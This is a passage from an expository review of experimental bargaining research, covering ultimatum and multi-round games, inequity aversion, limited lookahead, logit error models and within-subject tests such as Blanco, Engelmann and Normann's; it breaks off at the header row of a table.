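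Johnson and his co-authors also paired trained players with untrained ones. Offers ended up at about $1.68, halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. A trained player may know that the equilibrium offer is $1.25 and still offer more, because a partner who has not solved the game might refuse $1.25.

### Fairness with limited lookahead

The looking patterns suggest that some players treat the first round as an ultimatum game, some look one round ahead, and some look two rounds ahead, which is far enough to find the equilibrium of a three-round game. Crawford notes that players who looked less far ahead departed further from equilibrium in both their searches and their offers.

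In a hybrid model with limited lookahead, these players would make different offers. Those who treat the first round as an ultimatum game would offer what people usually offer in that game, 40 to 50 percent, or $2.00 to $2.50, but only if they are averse to inequity or at least expect others to be. Players who look one round ahead would offer $2.50 even if they were selfish, and selfish players who look two rounds ahead would offer $1.25.

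Such a model could explain why offers to the computer stayed high. If 47 percent of players looked one round ahead and the rest looked ahead to the last round, the average offer would be $1.84 even if no player cared about fairness. These proportions are only an illustration, but they show that the average offer in this game is weak evidence about fairness. A better test would use sums for which looking one round ahead leads to an offer far from an equal split, as in the five-round game of Neelin and her co-authors.

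Camerer's own data therefore count against models that add inequity aversion to the utility function and then solve a long game by subgame perfection. His explanation of the one-round game is unaffected, because it requires the proposer to foresee only the responder's reply.

People also fail at backward induction when much more money is at stake. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, studied more than 40 years of the American television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants play a game they could solve by backward induction. The contestants compete for a place in the final instead of dividing a sum, so inequity aversion probably didn't cause their mistakes.

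### Testing the parts of backward induction

Binmore, McCarthy and Ponti (2002), in *A Backward Induction Experiment*, tested foresight without recording what people looked at. They and two co-authors asked whether people reason backwards once we allow them to care about both players' money, as inequity-averse people do. They separated two assumptions that backward induction makes:

- **Subgame consistency:** people play the last part of a game in the same way as they would if it were the whole game.
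- **Truncation consistency:** if fixed payments replace the last part of a game, and these equal what people would have earned by playing it, the earlier part does not change.

Suppose the second round of a bargaining game, when reached, usually gives the second player $1.50 and the first player $1.00. By truncation consistency, the opening offer should be the same in a one-round game where refusal pays the players these amounts directly. This should hold for any α and β, because acceptance leads to the same final payoffs in both games, and refusal does too on average.

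Participants played each of four one- or two-round games 20 times, changing partners every time. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, summarizes the results. Proposers were less aggressive in the second round of a two-round game than in an equivalent one-round game, which violates subgame consistency. Players also responded less to a change in the expected value of a later round than to an equal change in a fixed payment, which violates truncation consistency.

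The violation of subgame consistency is a problem for any utility function that contains only final payoffs, but it may have causes other than poor foresight. A second-round proposer has just refused an offer and may worry that her partner resents it. Rabin's idea that people repay meanness could account for this worry. People who refuse first offers may also be more fair-minded than average, although Binmore and colleagues could partly allow for this because they observed the same people in every game.

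Proposers' weak response to later rounds supports limited lookahead more directly. If refusing becomes worth $1 more to the responder, proposers should raise their offers by the same amount whether she would receive the dollar automatically or win it by bargaining. They raised their offers less when the dollar depended on further bargaining, which is consistent with paying too little attention to the next round. Caution may also contribute, since the result of another round is less certain than a fixed payment.

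A later experiment suggests how experience could make up for limited foresight. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson (2007) first had people bargain with computers that settled on a particular division, such as an equal one. When these people bargained with each other, they began with the division they were used to and gradually moved towards an equilibrium. A model in which players adjust short-sightedly after each agreement predicted the direction of changes in opening proposals rather well, but Binmore and his co-authors had to add a bias towards refusing inequitable offers to predict the size of those changes. In this hybrid model, players learn from one game to the next instead of solving the whole game in advance.

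### When people use an advantage

In some bargaining games, experienced players come close to an extremely unequal equilibrium. In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak try to explain why by comparing two experiments that Amnon Rapoport, Eythan Weg and Dan Felsenthal published in 1990. Neither game had an announced last round, and the two differed mainly in how delay cost the players money.

In one experiment, two players divided 60 Israeli shekels, and their shares lost value with each round of delay. In one condition, the first player's share kept 90 percent of its value per round and the second player's kept only 50 percent, so the first player's equilibrium share was 91 percent of the sum. With the rates reversed, it was 18 percent. In the actual agreements, first players who lost less value to delay got less than those who lost more, contrary to the equilibrium prediction. A model of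 equal money payoffs fitted the results well.

In the other experiment, the players divided 30 shekels and paid a fixed fee per round, for instance 0.1 shekels for one player and 2.5 for the other. In equilibrium, the low-fee player gets the whole sum if he moves first. With experience, low-fee players generally got about what the theory predicted.

Zwick and Mak conjecture that the same person can be a strategic "gamesman" in one context and an inequity-averse "fairman" in another. They point out that when delay shrinks the sum, a disadvantaged player who keeps refusing brings both payoffs towards zero and so removes the inequality. When delay costs a fixed fee, her refusals put her another 2.4 shekels behind each round in the example.

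They also suggest that people tolerate an advantage more readily when it belongs to a player, such as patience or a low cost of delay, than when it comes from the rules, such as the right to make the only offer. For example, basketball fans who accept that one team is taller would object to a sloping court. This might help explain why proposers in the ultimatum game do not take everything, but it cannot explain the difference between the two 1990 experiments, because the advantage in each belonged to a player.

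An experiment by Weg and Rami Zwick supports the explanation in terms of refusals. Pairs divided $20, with a fee of $0.10 for one player and $2.00 for the other. Some pairs could also quit, which left both players with nothing and still owing their fees. By the third game, low-fee players who moved first got at least 80 percent of the sum in 59 percent of games without the quit option and in none with it. High-fee players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

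In standard theory, the threat to quit is empty because a selfish player would accept any positive amount instead. An inequity-averse player might carry it out. If we ignore the fees, someone with α = 1 would rather quit than accept less than a third of the $20. A fixed dislike of inequality can therefore produce nearly selfish outcomes in one game and more equal ones in another. The "gamesman" and the "fairman" may have the same preferences but face different rules, much as competition makes inequity-averse players look selfish in Fehr and Schmidt's market games.

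### The price of fairness

Zwick and Mak's remaining conjecture is that people demand less fairness when it costs them more. The evidence comes from Zwick and Chen's experiment, in which 302 students in Hong Kong bargained in pairs over how to divide HK$50. Each refusal cost both players a fee, whoever made it. Each student kept the same fee throughout and played between 5 and 12 games.

Zwick and Chen used five combinations of fees. In all of them, the low-fee player would in equilibrium get the whole HK$50 if he moved first and at least HK$45 if he moved second. Selfish players with perfect foresight should therefore have behaved almost identically in every combination. Zwick and Chen measured resistance by counting the high-fee players' disadvantageous counteroffers.

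| Low fee | High fee | High-fee players' counteroffers that were disadvantageous | α needed to refuse HK$20 for a later equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| HK$0.50 | HK$10 | 5.3% | 10 |
| HK$2 | HK$10 | 7.1% | 2.5 |
| HK$5 | HK$10 | 33.8% | 1 |
| HK$5 | HK$13 | 31.1% | 4 |
| HK$5 | HK$14.50 | 7.6% | 19 |

The last column applies the Fehr-Schmidt function to a high-fee player who refuses HK$20 and expects her partner to accept an equal split in the next round. If her fee is HK$10 and his is HK$5, she would end up with HK$15 and he with HK$20, whereas accepting would have given them HK$20 and HK$30. She gives up HK$5 to reduce her disadvantage by HK$5, so her α has to be above 1. If his fee is HK$0.50, giving up the same HK$5 reduces her disadvantage by HK$0.50, so her α has to be above 10.

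Resistance falls as the required α rises, whether only the low fee or only the high fee changes. Inequity aversion with a fixed α thus predicts that people will respond to how much money fairness costs them. The function fits the whole table less well, since resistance is far higher at a required α of 4 than at 2.5.

The increase from 5.3 to 33.8 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because low-fee players also demanded less, and so made better offers, when their own fee was higher. With a high fee of HK$10, a proposal to split equally is disadvantageous only if the player has just refused more than HK$15. When the low fee was HK$0.50, low-fee players demanded the entire sum in over a third of their opening proposals. A high-fee player who refused such a demand and asked for half was also resisting, but Zwick and Chen's measure does not count this resistance.

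The decrease from 33.8 to 7.6 percent is better evidence. Low-fee players' opening demands did not change significantly when the high fee rose, and a higher fee makes an equal split more likely to count as disadvantageous. High-fee players still made fewer disadvantageous proposals, which suggests that they weighed fairness against its cost.

Resistance also declined overall as players gained experience. Disadvantageous counteroffers fell from 10.9 percent of refusals in the first game to 5.9 percent in the eighth, even though low-fee players generally did not lower their opening demands. Zwick and Chen conclude that high-fee players learned to accept unequal divisions. But experience did not reduce resistance in the two fee combinations where it was most common.

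The low-fee players' behavior only partly supported Camerer's view of proposers. They demanded less when a refusal would cost them more, as strategic proposers should if they expect resistance. When the high fee rose from HK$10 to HK$14.50, the high-fee players became much less willing to resist. Proposers who foresaw this would have demanded more, but the low-fee players' demands did not rise significantly. Zwick and Chen suggest that the three high fees may have been too similar for players to treat them differently, but the high-fee players clearly responded to the differences.

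## Statistical models that estimate fairness and error together

The high-fee players in Zwick and Chen's experiment resisted unequal divisions less often when their own fee rose. People who weigh fairness against its cost would behave this way, but so would selfish people who make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more.

Mistakes and fairness can also have the same effect on offers. Suppose two players bargain over $10, which shrinks to R if the second player refuses the first offer. She then makes the last offer, so a selfish first player who never errs offers her R, and his offer rises by a dollar whenever R does. The average offer would not change with R if first players chose their offers at random, or if they all insisted on an equal split. When offers rise more slowly than R, either error or fairness could be the reason. Economists have tried to tell them apart by estimating both in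 one model.

### The logit formula

Most of these models use the logit formula for error. If a player expects utility u(i) from action i, the probability that he chooses it is

Pr(i) = exp(u(i)/μ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/μ)

where the sum runs over all his available actions. The error parameter μ is in the same units as utility. When μ is close to zero, he almost always picks the best action. When μ is very large, he picks every action about equally often. In between, he makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.

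In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, every player chooses better options more often but sometimes errs, and correctly anticipates how often the others will err. Suppose two players divide $10 in an ultimatum game and the error parameter μ is $2. A selfish responder gets s from accepting an offer of s and nothing from rejecting it, so she accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−s/2)). If she has an envy parameter of 0.5, we replace s in this formula with her Fehr-Schmidt utility, s − 0.5(10 − 2s).

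| Offer | Selfish responder accepts | Proposer's expected payoff | Responder with α = 0.5 accepts | Proposer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $5.00 | 8% | $0.76 |
| $1 | 62% | $5.60 | 18% | $1.64 |
| $2 | 73% | **$5.85** | 38% | $3.02 |
| $3 | 82% | $5.72 | 62% | $4.36 |
| $4 | 88% | $5.28 | 82% | **$4.91** |
| $5 | 92% | $4.62 | 92% | $4.62 |

If selfish responders never erred, a selfish proposer would offer $1 or nothing. Because they do err, his best offer is $2. Envious responders who never erred would accept $2.50, so he would offer them $3 if he had to offer whole dollars. If envious responders also err, his best offer is $4. Fairness and error each raise the offer, and together they raise it to the level experimenters usually observe.

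Error alone can also produce a fairly high average offer. If the proposer's own μ is $2 and he can offer any whole number of dollars up to $10, his average offer to selfish responders is $3.13. But about 16 percent of his offers exceed half the sum, and real proposers almost never offer that much. If the rules capped offers at $5, his average would fall to $2.39. Part of the apparent generosity in the selfish model therefore comes from offers that hardly anyone makes. The model also fails to explain how responders behave, because a selfish responder never rejects a positive offer more than half the time, whatever her μ.

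### Fixed payments that separate fairness from error

Goeree and Holt (2000), in *Asymmetric Inequality Aversion and Noisy Behavior in Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games*, designed a two-round game in which fairness and error predict different behavior. They gave the two players different fixed payments in addition to whatever each earned by bargaining. They chose these payments so that, as the sum left for the second round rose, the selfish equilibrium offer rose but the offer that would equalize total earnings fell.

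Two invented games over $10 show how this works. The last row gives what a first player with perfect foresight would offer when both players have α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum remaining after a refusal | $2 | $8 |
| Fixed payment to first player | $6 | $0 |
| Fixed payment to second player | $0 | $6 |
| Selfish equilibrium offer | $2 | $8 |
| Offer that equalizes total earnings | $8 | $2 |
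| Offer with α = 1 and β = 0.25 | $4.67 | $4.33 |

A fixed payment has no effect on a selfish player's choices, even if the player makes mistakes. Adding $6 to the utility of every option multiplies the numerator and denominator of the logit formula by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Error can make the rise in offers from Game A to Game B smaller, but it gives players no reason to lower their offers when the equal-earnings offer falls.

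Goeree and Holt found that offers fell as the remaining sum rose. They then used maximum likelihood to estimate a model with Fehr and Schmidt's envy and guilt parameters and a logit error, choosing the values that made the observed decisions most probable. The estimates of envy, guilt and error were all statistically significant, and the estimated model reproduced the fall in offers.

This is strong evidence that fairness affects bargaining even when strategic incentives would move offers in the opposite direction. Short-sightedness alone can't explain the result, because a selfish player who ignores the second round has no reason to care about the fixed payments. The result also suggests that people compare their total earnings from the experiment, not just their shares of the sum they are dividing.

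It is less informative about whose sense of fairness matters. In the invented games, the first player's guilt is too weak to make him offer more than he has to. His offer still falls from Game A to Game B because the second player accepts less. She is far behind in Game A and demands compensation, but in Game B she is already ahead and accepts much less than she could gain by waiting if both players were selfish. Fair-minded first players could produce the same pattern even if they did not fear refusal.

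### Kindness and profit in four countries

*Ultimatum Bargaining Behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia and the United States* (Costa-Gomes and Zauner, 2001) estimates separate preferences for proposers and responders, using data from the ultimatum games that Roth and his co-authors ran in those four countries. In the model, a player's utility is a weighted sum of both players' money, plus a random component. The weight on the other player's money works like the weight *a* in Camerer's initial utility function.

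On average, responders put a negative weight on proposers' earnings in all four countries. In Israel and Japan the weight was only slightly negative, and proposers there behaved as if they were maximizing their expected earnings. In the United States and Slovenia the weight was more negative, and proposers also put a negative weight on responders' earnings.

These estimates imply that kindness does not explain the average proposer's high offer in any of the four countries. Proposers offered a lot because responders would otherwise refuse. This supports the strategic half of Camerer's explanation, but it conflicts with Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that nobody enjoys having more than the other player, at least for the average proposer in two of the countries.

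The negative weights on responders' earnings could reflect proposers' mistaken beliefs rather than spite. A selfish proposer who overestimates how readily responders will accept offers less than the amount that would earn him the most, just as a spiteful one does. The estimates are also averages, so a minority of proposers may still have been willing to give money away.

### Adding one competitor

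Models with only fairness or only error can both fit a two-person ultimatum game to some extent. In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition*, Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr (2008) looked for games in which the two kinds of model would fail in different ways. They had 238 students in Zurich bargain over 100 money units for 20 periods, with new random partners each time. Some played the ordinary ultimatum game. Others played with two or five responders, who decided at the same time whether to accept a single offer. If several accepted, the computer randomly chose one to receive it. In the last version, two proposers made competing offers to one responder.

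| Players | Average accepted offer, last period | Prediction with inequity aversion | Prediction for selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposer, one responder | 41.1 | 43.4 | 0 or 1 |
| One proposer, two responders | 18.8 | 17.0 | 0 or 1 |
| One proposer, five responders | 13.8 | 4.0 | 0 or 1 |
| Two proposers, one responder | 77.8 | At least 98 | At least 98 |

The predictions with inequity aversion use the four types of people that Fehr and Schmidt chose in 1999 and assume that nobody makes mistakes. When responders compete, this model has several equilibria, and the table shows the one with the highest offers.

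A second responder helps the proposer in two ways. First, if half of all responders refuse anything below 30, the chance that everyone in the game refuses an offer of 20 falls from 50 percent with one responder to 25 percent with two and 3 percent with five. Second, refusing is pointless for a responder who expects a rival to accept, as in Güth's game with five responders. Inequity-averse people should therefore refuse less often when they have more rivals.

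Selfish responders who make mistakes should instead refuse more often as rivals are added. With more rivals, a responder who accepts is less likely to get the money, so refusing by mistake costs her less on average. If μ is 4 money units, the logit formula implies that a selfish responder refuses an offer of 10 about 8 percent of the time when she is alone, 19 percent with one rival and 32 percent with four.

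The students behaved like inequity-averse people. Those without rivals refused every offer below 10, while those with rivals refused between 50 and 78 percent of such offers. Fischbacher and his co-authors could examine the reason because they had asked responders with rivals what they expected those rivals to do. A responder who believed that all the others would refuse was about 37 percentage points more likely to refuse. Once the researchers controlled for these beliefs, the number of responders made no significant difference.

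However, the decision may partly shape the beliefs. Someone who is about to refuse an offer might assume that others feel the same way, much as the more egoistic people in Carpenter's experiment thought themselves more typical. The fall in refusals between the versions of the game doesn't depend on these answers, so it is better evidence against a model of selfish players with errors.

A model with fairness but no error predicts behavior poorly when proposers compete. In that model, each proposer outbids the other until the responder gets almost everything, and any offer below 98 is sure to lose. In the experiment, offers between 50 and 97 often won, and offers of 65 or 70 earned the most on average. A proposer who expects his rival to offer well below 98 has no reason to offer that much himself.

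Fischbacher and colleagues then combined the two models. They kept Fehr and Schmidt's four types unchanged and estimated only μ from the last ten periods, with a single value in Swiss francs for all four versions of the game. Only the combined model matched the offers of competing proposers. Its predicted average, median and most common accepted offers were also close to the real ones in every version. In 100 random resamplings of the data, it always fitted better than the model with selfish players.

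In an ultimatum game over 2.40 francs, the estimated error parameter μ was 0.236 francs in the combined model and 0.478 francs in the model with selfish players. Assuming that some players dislike inequality therefore removes about half of what the selfish model treats as error. The comparison is only partly a forecast, because the preferences came from earlier experiments but μ was estimated from the same decisions used to judge the model's fit.

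Most proposers in all four versions made offers close to the most profitable one. In the ultimatum game this was an equal split, although slightly lower offers earned almost as much, and 69 percent of offers in the last ten periods were between 40 and 50. With five responders, the most profitable offer was 5, which was also the most common. The students seem to have adjusted their offers well to the risk of refusal, which they had 20 periods to learn.

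### Forecasting longer games from one-round games

De Bruyn and Bolton (2008), in *Estimating the Influence of Fairness on Bargaining Behavior*, added a preference for fair treatment to a quantal response model, which also allows players' behaviour to change with experience. They fitted it to one-round games to estimate how much money people would give up for fair treatment, then used it to forecast games with several rounds. They therefore avoided judging the model on the data used to estimate it, which can make a flexible model seem more accurate than it is.

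The forecasts covered 20 versions of the sequential bargaining game from six earlier studies. The games differed in length, how fast the sum shrank, how much money was at stake and how experienced the players were. De Bruyn and Bolton report that the model accounted for 95 percent of the variation in average first offers and more than half of the variation in rejections.

The first figure is impressive, since these are the games in which the equilibrium for selfish players predicted behavior so badly in the 1980s. But it describes averages, in which individual differences mostly cancel out, so a model can forecast an average well while being wrong about most of the people who contributed to it. The figure also doesn't show that players reason backwards from the last round. Players with limited lookahead and players who make logit errors both respond too weakly to later rounds, so a model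 with error can forecast the average offer without identifying the cause.

Rejections are harder to predict, partly because low offers are rare. A responder who receives a low offer is also often close to indifferent between accepting and rejecting it, so small differences in envy or mood can change her answer. The proposer's part of a two-motive model therefore has more support than the responder's, although the proposer's offer makes sense only if he has a fairly accurate idea of when responders will refuse.

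De Bruyn and Bolton's model did not forecast well when the sum was very small, possibly because the size of errors changes with the stakes. With μ fixed at $2, as in the first table, a selfish responder would refuse half of a $1 sum 44 percent of the time, and choices over $1,000 would be almost free of error. People don't become that erratic over small sums. Fischbacher and colleagues also had to decide what to hold constant, because they paid different amounts per money unit in different versions of the game. Their single value of μ in francs equals 9.8 money units in the ultimatum game but 3.3 with five responders.

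### Fair or afraid

Breitmoser and Tan (2010) and Goeree and Holt designed games in which inequity aversion makes a distinctive prediction. In *Generosity in bargaining*, Breitmoser and Tan studied whether bargainers make generous offers out of fairness or fear of rejection, using games in which three people divide money by majority vote.

*Why Should Majority Voting Be Unfair?* (Breitmoser and Tan, 2017), the later version of this work, concentrates on two such games, in which players divide €24. In both, the computer picks a proposer at random, and the proposed division takes effect if at least one of the other two players votes for it. In the long game, each rejection carries a 5 percent chance that the game ends and nobody gets anything. Otherwise, a new round begins with a new random proposer. In the short game, a rejection ends the game and everyone gets €7.60.

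Selfish players should behave identically in the two games. Before each round of the long game, a player can expect a third of €24, or €8, and the 5 percent risk reduces this to €7.60. The proposer therefore gives one voter €7.60, gives the other nothing and keeps €16.40.

For inequity-averse players, a refusal has very different consequences in the two games. In the short game it leads to perfect equality, so a voter needs a lot of money to give that up. In the long game it leads to another unequal division in which she might be the one left with nothing, so she accepts less. In Breitmoser and Tan's version of the Fehr-Schmidt function, where each comparison counts in full, the price y of a vote is

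Long game: y = C · [3α + δ(1 − 2β − 2α)] / [3 + 6α − 3β − 2δ(α + β)]

Short game: y = C · (δ/3 + α) / (1 + 2α − β)

Here C is €24 and δ is 0.95. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, a vote costs €6.43 in the long game and €11.20 in the short one. Compared with selfishness, inequity aversion thus makes the long game less equal and the short game more equal.

Participants chose reasonably equal divisions in both games. Breitmoser and Tan explain this with reference-dependent altruism. A player's utility is his own money plus a weight times the others' money, and the weight jumps upwards once his own payoff reaches a reference point. This point can be what he expected to earn before the game began or what another player gets. Like prospect theory, the model treats payoffs below a reference point differently from payoffs above it.

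Suppose the reference point is the expected €8, and the weight is 0 below it and 0.4 at or above it. A voter in the long game values a €7.99 share of the €24 at 7.99. She values €8 at 14.4, because she also counts 40 percent of the other €16. If everyone has these preferences and offers €8 for a vote, refusing and playing another round is worth about 10.6 to her. She therefore refuses €7.99 and accepts €8, so the proposer has to offer her the full €8 to get her vote.

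Breitmoser and Tan estimated these preferences together with logit errors. They classified most participants as reference-dependent altruists, who were selfish below their reference point and cared about the total payoff once they reached it. Only about 10 percent were classified as inequity averse. In the 2010 paper, which also included a third game where players make demands, the reference-dependent model fitted far better than any mixture of the alternatives. The paper also found no violation of truncation consistency, the principle that players treat later rounds like equivalent fixed payments. Binmore, McCarthy and Ponti did find violations in their two-person games, so the failure does not seem to be universal.

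According to this result, proposers are generous out of both fairness and fear of rejection. Voters refuse offers that disappoint them, which gives proposers a strategic reason to offer more. Proposers who have reached their own reference point also value what others get. Inequity aversion has only a small effect.

But the model does not easily explain rejections in the one-round ultimatum game. A voter in the long game refuses because she may do better in the next round, whereas an ultimatum responder who refuses $2 out of $10 gets nothing for certain. If she is selfish below her reference point, she values $2 at 2 and refusal at 0, so she should refuse only by mistake, and no more than half the time. She would prefer refusal only if she put a weight below −0.25 on the proposer's $8. Breitmoser and Tan's result is therefore much stronger evidence against inequity aversion as a general theory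 of bargaining than against envy as an explanation of ultimatum rejections.

### Can error terms fit anything?

Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that a quantal response equilibrium can match any set of data if nothing restricts how errors are distributed. For example, if 60 percent of proposers offer an equal split, a researcher who can choose a separate error distribution for each offer can match that figure by assuming that the random component usually favours equal splits. The model then fits the data perfectly without explaining why proposers make those offers.

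The logit formula rules this out by applying the same error distribution to every action. A more profitable action is then always more likely than a less profitable one, by an amount that depends on a single number, μ. Data can therefore contradict the model. If players are selfish, it predicts that responders will refuse very low offers less than half the time, but they refuse them far more often than that. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that μ must also stay the same across treatments, because a researcher who can change it from one game to the next could produce any difference between them.

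Preferences give researchers a second source of flexibility, in addition to error. A researcher who assumes too little envy can partly make up for it with a larger μ, and the other way round. It therefore matters that Fischbacher and colleagues took their preferences from earlier work and that De Bruyn and Bolton forecast games they had not used for estimation.

Giving responders more choices also reveals more about their preferences. Andreoni, Castillo and Petrie (2005), in *Revealing Preferences for Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining*, let responders shrink an offer as well as accept or reject it. A responder offered $3 out of $10 could halve both amounts, leaving herself $1.50 and the proposer $3.50. In the linear Fehr-Schmidt function, halving both payoffs halves her utility, so she should accept the offer in full or reject it. If she deliberately shrinks it only partly, her preferences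 must be curved. The researchers estimated utility functions from these decisions and successfully predicted behaviour in standard ultimatum games.

A weakness of quantal response equilibrium is its assumption that proposers know the true acceptance rates. *Measuring Inequity Aversion* (2008), a study of a national panel, instead uses each proposer's subjective probability that a responder would accept each of eight possible offers. Its model multiplies this probability by the utility of an accepted offer and adds a random error. A proposer's mistaken fear of rejection therefore no longer counts as generosity.

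Successful forecasts are good evidence that these models do more than fit noise, but weaker evidence for any particular motive, because models with quite different utility functions have forecast well. Breitmoser and Tan found that reference-dependent altruism predicted behaviour in dictator, ultimatum and trust games from three earlier studies substantially better than inequity aversion did. De Bruyn and Bolton made successful forecasts with a model in which people care about being treated fairly themselves.

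The error parameter, μ, is also hard to interpret. It can reflect carelessness, limited lookahead, or differences between people that the model leaves out, and a change in the game would affect each of these differently. In Johnson and Camerer's experiment, for example, training in backward induction brought offers to a computer almost exactly to equilibrium. A researcher could describe this as a fall in μ, but could not have predicted from the untrained players' μ that a short lesson would remove most of their errors.

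## The same people in different games

A model that forecasts averages well, as De Bruyn and Bolton's did, may still be wrong about individuals. Suppose 40 of 100 people give half as dictators, which implies a guilt parameter above 0.5, and 40 of the same 100 offer half in an ultimatum game. The matching totals are consistent with guilt explaining the equal offers, but if it does, the same 40 people should have made both choices. If only 16 did, the number expected by chance, guilt explains none of the offers and the totals match by coincidence.

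Researchers cannot check this when different people play each game, as in most of the experiments discussed so far. In a stricter test, the same people play several games, and researchers use each person's choices in one game to predict their choices in another.

### An online test of cooperative equilibrium

Capraro and colleagues ran such a test of their solution concept. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned 20 cents plus their winnings and had to answer every comprehension question correctly.

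Each proposer divided 40 cents in an ultimatum game. In a dictator game, the same person received 30 cents and could give any of it to a different stranger, who had 10 cents. Some people played the ultimatum game first and others the dictator game. Cooperative equilibrium predicts that a person's ultimatum offer will be 10 cents, a quarter of the sum, plus the amount they gave as dictator.

| | Ultimatum game first | Dictator game first |
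|---|---|---|
| Number of proposers | 172 | 198 |
| Average gift as dictator | 5.40 cents | 5.39 cents |
| Predicted average offer | 15.40 cents | 15.39 cents |
| Actual average offer | 18.18 cents | 16.77 cents |
| Correlation between gifts and offers | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| People who offered exactly the predicted amount | 43% | 38% |
| People who offered half | about 65% | 53% |

Average offers were 18 percent higher than predicted in one treatment and 9 percent higher in the other. These are sizeable errors, although Capraro and colleagues describe their predictions of average behaviour as statistically precise. For individuals, the theory was right less often than the rule that everyone offers half, but that rule cannot explain why some people offer more than others.

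The positive correlations fit the theory better, since people who gave more as dictators also tended to offer more. But the Fehr-Schmidt function also predicts a positive correlation, because anyone with a guilt parameter above 0.5 shares equally in both games. A person who gives 10 cents and offers 20 therefore fits both theories. The most distinctive prediction of cooperative equilibrium is that people who give nothing should all offer exactly 10 cents. But in the treatment that began with the ultimatum game, 42 of the about 72 people who gave nothing offered 20 cents. In the other treatment, 42 of the about 99 people who gave nothing offered 20 cents.

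Capraro and colleagues nevertheless write that about 80 percent of participants followed their prediction. This figure counts everyone except the 42 people in each treatment who gave nothing and offered half, whose behaviour they call completely inconsistent. The people counted make up 76 percent of participants in one treatment and 79 percent in the other, but only 57 and 49 percent of them, respectively, offered exactly the predicted amount. That is about 40 percent of all participants.

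Without these people, the correlations rise to 0.71 and 0.64. An exclusion like this would raise the correlation even if the two choices were unrelated. For example, if 100 people each gave either 0 or 10 cents and offered either 10 or 20 cents, with 25 people choosing each combination, the correlation between gifts and offers would be zero. Removing the 25 who gave nothing and offered 20 would raise it to 0.5, and the share of people who match the prediction would rise from 50 to 67 percent.

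The remaining participants do follow the theory fairly closely in one respect. The theory implies that a person who gives one cent more will offer one cent more. For each extra cent given, the estimated increase in the offer was 0.71 cents in one treatment and 0.79 in the other among the remaining participants, compared with 0.33 and 0.51 among all participants.

### Half under threat of rejection, nothing without it

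Capraro and colleagues excluded people who offered half to someone who could reject the offer and gave nothing to someone who couldn't. Self-interest and fear of rejection explain both choices. These people look like the strategic proposers in Camerer's account, so excluding them removes some of the best evidence for strategic self-interest, one of the two motives the theory is supposed to combine.

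The group that made an equal offer in one game and kept the money in the other was about the same size whichever game came first. This is evidence against the idea that people kept the money because they felt they had already been generous enough. The recipient's 10 cents may have mattered more, because someone who gave nothing in this dictator game still left the other person with a quarter of the total. The same person might have given something to a recipient who had no money.

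Whether half was also the most profitable offer depends on how many responders would have rejected smaller offers. Capraro and colleagues asked responders for their minimum acceptable offers but report only the proposers' choices. In *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) calculated the most profitable offer for students who divided £20. An equal split guaranteed the proposer £10, while offers of £6 to £9 earned between £9.00 and £9.60 on average. Even a completely selfish proposer who knew the rejection rates should therefore have offered half.

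Capraro and colleagues suggest instead that the people they set aside are more cooperative than average. If responders were certain these proposers would keep to an equal split, the guaranteed amount would rise from a quarter of the sum to half, and an equal offer would no longer require a gift. The general theory can then explain their behaviour, but only if we choose a special probability for these people after seeing their offers. They also kept 30 cents and left a stranger with 10, so it is strange to call them especially cooperative.

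They also claim that the Fehr-Schmidt model can't explain this group. Part of their argument rests on a mistake. They say that a person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 would give half as a dictator, so only completely selfish people could give nothing. But if a dictator with 30 cents gives g cents to someone with 10, his utility is

(30 − g) − β(20 − 2g) = 30 − 20β − (1 − 2β)g

With β = 0.25 this is 25 − 0.5g, which is highest when he gives nothing. Capraro and colleagues themselves note a few lines earlier that people give nothing when β is below 0.5.

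A person with β = 0.25 can therefore give nothing as a dictator and still make a high ultimatum offer. If he believes that the responder has α = 4, the highest value in Fehr and Schmidt's published distribution, he offers four ninths of the sum. This is 17.8 cents, which becomes 18 because offers in this experiment had to be multiples of 2 cents. A selfish person with the same belief would make the same offer.

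The published values therefore predict these people's offers to within 2 cents, and a slightly higher α would close the gap. A responder with an α above 4.5 refuses 18 cents out of 40, so a proposer who expects to meet such a responder offers 20. In Blanco and colleagues' experiment, 8 of 61 people rejected every offer below an equal split, which implies an α of about 4.5 or more.

### Four games with the same students

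Blanco and colleagues gave the Fehr-Schmidt function a harder test by having the same 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, play four games once each. In games with two roles, every student made decisions for both. Nobody learned any results until the end, when a random draw determined which game counted for payment. Eleven students made choices that did not imply a single value of α or β, so the analysis covers the other 61.

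Blanco and colleagues inferred each student's α from the minimum offer the student would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. To measure β, they designed a dictator game with 21 choices. In each, the dictator could either keep £20 and leave the other person nothing, or give both of them the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 across the choices. A student who is indifferent between keeping £20 and an equal payment of £x has β = 1 − x/20. For example, someone who preferred £12 each to the unequal option, but not £11 each, has a β of about 0.43.

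Unlike ordinary dictator gifts, this method can distinguish between values of β below 0.5. It also doesn't depend on beliefs about what the other person will do, because that person has no decision to make.

The other two games tested whether α and β also predict cooperation:

- **Public good game:** two players each have £10 and decide how much to contribute. Every pound contributed pays 70 pence to each of them. A contributor loses 30 pence per pound and the other player gains 70 pence, so people with β below 0.3 should contribute nothing.
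- **Sequential prisoner's dilemma:** one player chooses whether to cooperate, and the other sees this before choosing. Mutual cooperation pays £14 each and mutual defection pays £10 each. If only one cooperates, he gets £7 and the other gets £17. A second player whose partner has cooperated should do the same only if her β is above 0.3.

The first player's choice in the prisoner's dilemma depends on what he expects the second player to do. If he knows how many of the students have a β above 0.3, he should cooperate when his α is below 0.52.

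| Choice | People who should make it | People who did | Those who should, and did | Everyone else who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
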